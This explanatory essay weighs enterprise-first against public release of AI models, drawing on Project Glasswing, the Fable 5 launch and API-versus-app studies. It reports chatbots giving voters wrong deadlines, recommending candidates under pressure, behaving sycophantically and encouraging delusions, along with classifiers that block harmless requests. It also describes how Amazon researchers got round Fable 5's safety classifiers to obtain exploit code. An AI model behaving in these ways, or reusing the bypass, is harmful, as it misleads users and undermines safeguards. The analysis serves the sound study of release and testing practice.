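Integrators' products and the consumer app have different mixes of failures, but the example treats them as the same. The 50% that somebody notices in an integrator's product is an average of failures that nearly everyone notices, such as lost data, and failures that hardly anyone notices, such as a wrongly denied refund. If a person's delusion grows over weeks of private conversation in the consumer app, that failure isn't among the integrators' 10,000, so more reporting by integrators wouldn't reveal it.

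Developers can replace some of these guesses with measurements. A developer could ask 20 integrators how many complaints about its model they received last quarter and compare the total with the number of support tickets they filed. If the integrators received 300 complaints and filed six tickets, *f* is about 2%.

### Giving selected organisations the model first

Anthropic tried the other kind of enterprise-first release on 7 April 2026, when it announced Project Glasswing. The project gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The limited release gave defenders time to fix their systems before attackers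 had similar tools, and gave Anthropic time to develop safeguards. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called the project a departure from how companies had previously released such models.

The case for enterprise-first release is strong if the goal is to limit harm. Fifty known organisations are much easier to supervise than the general public, and Anthropic knows whom to contact if one of them misuses the model.

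The case for enterprise-first release is weaker when the goal is to learn about the model, and Anthropic didn't rely on it much. Anthropic planned to launch its new safeguards with an upcoming Claude Opus model that posed less risk than Mythos Preview. It expected to improve the safeguards by seeing how they worked in practice on that model, not from the Glasswing partners' use of Mythos Preview.

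The partners also had a narrow assignment, which was to secure devices, look for flaws in software and test how easily someone could break into their systems. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned, including the vulnerabilities that partners had fixed. It also listed topics for possible recommendations, such as how to disclose flaws, update software and automate patches, but none of them was about how the model itself fails.

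### What the Glasswing partners found

Anthropic reported that after a month the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

The real bugs found in Cloudflare's code are successes for the model, and much less is known about how often it failed by reporting a flaw that didn't exist or missing one that did. The security firm VulnCheck described one software maintainer's experience with five findings. Three were false alarms, one was a bug but not a security problem, and one was a real vulnerability.

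Five findings are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the case illustrates who can recognise this kind of mistake. As VulnCheck points out, someone has to judge whether an attacker could reach the faulty part of the program, and whether the project promised to protect against that kind of attack. The software's maintainers can make that judgement, and so can partners who scan their own code, but the model's developer usually doesn't know enough to do so. Cloudflare tracked a false-positive rate, so at least one partner was counting the model's errors as well as its finds.

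The security writer Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it, and found it odd that owners had patched almost none of the flaws. Anthropic had promised much more detail once patches were in wide use. Describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so it is fair to withhold those details, but that is a poor reason to withhold how often the model was wrong.

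Anyone who hears that a staged release went well should ask the developer for a list of the software flaws partners found using the model and a list of the failures they found in the model itself. A developer that can produce only the first list has learned about its customers' software but not about how its model fails. Even a good second list from Glasswing would have had large gaps, because two months of scanning code provide no evidence of how a model gives medical advice or talks to a teenager.

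### What surfaced after the public release

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of this kind.

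The public got a different model from the one partners had been using since April. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the partners on launch day. Fable 5 also came with new classifiers, which passed most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some customers had early access to Fable 5, but the two months of Glasswing were a test of Mythos Preview, which didn't have these classifiers.

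Anthropic relied on other tests for the new version. Its automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Outside testers in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and didn't find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short initial test.

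Two failures came to light within three days of the launch. Both were failures of the safeguards, not of the underlying model.

By 12 June many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Anthropic had expected this because it had deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests. They were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. To narrow the classifiers, Anthropic needed examples of the harmless requests they caught. Glasswing partners couldn't supply many examples from security work, because Anthropic had lifted the cyber safeguards for them. Revealing this failure required many ordinary users doing ordinary tasks.

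Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safety classifiers. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. When the US government heard of this, it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so on 12 June it suspended both models for everyone.

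Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. Anthropic has a stake in this assessment, but anyone with access to those models could check the claim. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, and restored access on 1 July. However, the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

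The Amazon case partly supports both sides. Amazon's cloud arm was a launch partner in Glasswing, so an expert business user found the fault, as supporters of enterprise-first release would predict. But the fault was a way around Fable 5's classifiers, so nobody could have found it before those classifiers existed. Although it surfaced after the public release, Amazon's researchers might have found it just as easily if Anthropic had given partners the finished product a few weeks earlier. Anthropic hasn't said when the researchers found it, so they may even have started work before the launch.

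News of the fault also reached Anthropic indirectly. The government's letter contained no details, so Anthropic had to work out which report had prompted the order. A staged release needs an agreed procedure for handling faults, including who tells the developer and how soon, even when all the partners are large companies with security teams.

Anthropic has since set up a programme through which researchers can submit possible ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is also drafting a common scale for how serious such a finding is. The draft has four criteria:

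- how much the user gains compared with existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks the method works for
- how easily someone could turn it into an attack
- how easily others could discover it

The Amazon method seems to have been simple, so it would probably score low on the first two and higher on the others. A scale like this would have been useful on 12 June, but it concerns misuse. A partner who caught Fable 5 inventing test results would need to report that elsewhere.

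In its June accounts, Anthropic doesn't mention users finding any new kind of misbehaviour by the model itself after the launch. This is mildly reassuring, but the model was public for only three days before the suspension, and people rarely complain about many of the failures that matter most.

A developer that wanted to learn from a staged release could instead give the exact version meant for the public, safeguards included, to 200 varied organisations, such as schools, clinics, small shops and advice charities, and require them to report model failures. If each held 500 conversations and let the developer read them, it would have 100,000 to examine. By the rule of thumb for rare failures, that would give it a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of any failure that occurs once in about 33,000 conversations. Participants would probably still miss failures that they enjoy.

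Anthropic has moved towards lasting differences between versions instead. In October 2026 it replaced Glasswing's arrangements with three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply to use its most capable models with fewer blocking classifiers. Their reports will be valuable but will partly concern a version the public doesn't use.

### The election-answer test

A developer can learn about its consumer product from an enterprise-first release only if failures in one market also occur in the other. This came into dispute just before the American midterm elections in November 2026.

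*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR story, describes an ongoing test of seven chatbots and AI search tools, run by the public affairs firm Dewey Square Group for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the NPR story, reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, and ChatGPT's one time in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

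Anthropic replied that IFPG had done part of its research through the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Neither statement settles the matter, because IFPG's comparison was internal and Anthropic raised only a possibility. Anthropic could settle it fairly easily by asking Claude the same questions through both the API and the web and publishing the answers.

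If Anthropic is right, the test overstated the errors that people saw in the Claude app. But it would then be fairly accurate about what voters got from a local newspaper's election guide built on the API, because safeguards that exist only in the developer's own app don't protect people who use an integrator's product. If IFPG is right, the cause is probably something that the app and the API share, and a careful business customer could have found a failure that also affected people using the app.

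Meta made a similar objection to a similar test in 2024. According to Fortune (2024), a Meta spokesman called the findings "meaningless" because they didn't match what people typically see in a chatbot. He said developers who used Meta's model through an API should read a guide on responsible use, but he wasn't sure whether the guide mentioned elections. An integrator given this kind of answer should ask which safeguards the API lacks and how to add them.

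The test also found something that Anthropic's own tests weren't designed to find. Anthropic had checked its models with 600 election prompts, half of them harmful and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. A response counted as appropriate if the model helped with a legitimate request or declined a harmful one, so an answer with the wrong deadline could pass.

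NPR's reporters posed as New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry or kept asking for two or three messages, every chatbot except Gemini gave at least some of the supposed voters a list of candidates to consider. OpenAI objected that the experiment was meant to draw out such answers and didn't represent normal use. This kind of failure occurs when people ask a model for advice, and a company whose staff use the model for invoices would have no reason to look for it.

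Requests for voting advice are rare even in the consumer app. Anthropic said that users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations in one week of September. A random sample of 50,000 of those conversations would contain about five such requests, too few to reveal much about how the model handles them.

A fix can also be limited to one product. Anthropic said it had updated Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its responses to requests for voting advice. Those instructions are part of Anthropic's app, so a company building Claude into its own product would have to write its own instructions. Some safeguards apply more widely. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* announced invisible watermarks for images generated through ChatGPT, Codex or the API.

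### How far lessons carry over

Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford measured the difference between the API and the chat window more systematically in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). Between March and May 2026, they tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on questions from nine standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, bias and sycophancy. They sent each question through both routes within seconds, repeated it five times, and switched off memory and, where they could, web search.

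Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat window, and answers were slightly more consistent. The gap varied widely. One test uses posts by people who ask whether they behaved badly, each paired with a rewritten version in which the moral positions are reversed. A model that sides with the writer both times is sycophantic. On this test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API. A business that tested only the API would have greatly underestimated how sycophantic the model was in the consumer app.

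The ranking of the seven systems only partly carried over between the API and the chat apps, with an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order on both. Wang and colleagues also added publicly circulated versions of the apps' system prompts to their API requests, but the average accuracy gap, ignoring direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the consumer app's behavior through the API by adding its system prompt, at least with the versions in circulation.

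The chat products and the APIs may not have run exactly the same models, since developers don't disclose this, and standard test questions aren't much like real conversations. The ChatGPT accounts in the study were Enterprise accounts, so the gap for ChatGPT was between two products that businesses use. A company with both a chat subscription and an API contract can't assume that a test of one covers the other.

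Models can also behave worse through the API than in the chat app. Kirgis and colleagues studied conversations in which a simulated user drifted into conspiracy theories, mania or grand scientific discoveries. They ran 14 scenarios of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API and in the chat app, and human graders scored every answer. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a delusion, through the API as in the app. It also referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour in the app, but the gap was smaller.

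The exact ratios are uncertain because each condition had only 14 conversations and agreement between the graders was moderate. The reversal is the more useful result, because it means a developer can't apply a standard correction to results from one route to predict results from the other. Kirgis and colleagues also found that the same API model behaved in opposite ways in tests two months apart, so a comparison between routes may not stay accurate for long.

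Shopping advice also differs between the chat app and the API. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), ChatGPT's product recommendations relied mostly on editorial and product reviews in the app, but leaned more towards manufacturers and brands through the API. Gemini's API showed more material from forums and social media than its app did. The models' settings also differed between the app and the API, so the choice of route may not be the cause. Still, an integrator that builds a shopping assistant on the API could pass on manufacturers' claims even though the consumer app looked balanced.

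A developer or customer can test whether a particular lesson carries over by putting the same large set of questions to both routes on the same day. If a model gets about 90% of answers right, scores from 200 separate questions on each route will typically differ by about 3 percentage points by chance, nearly as much as the average gap that Wang and colleagues found. With 2,000 questions on each route, the typical chance difference falls to about 1 point. Using the same questions on both routes should reduce it further.
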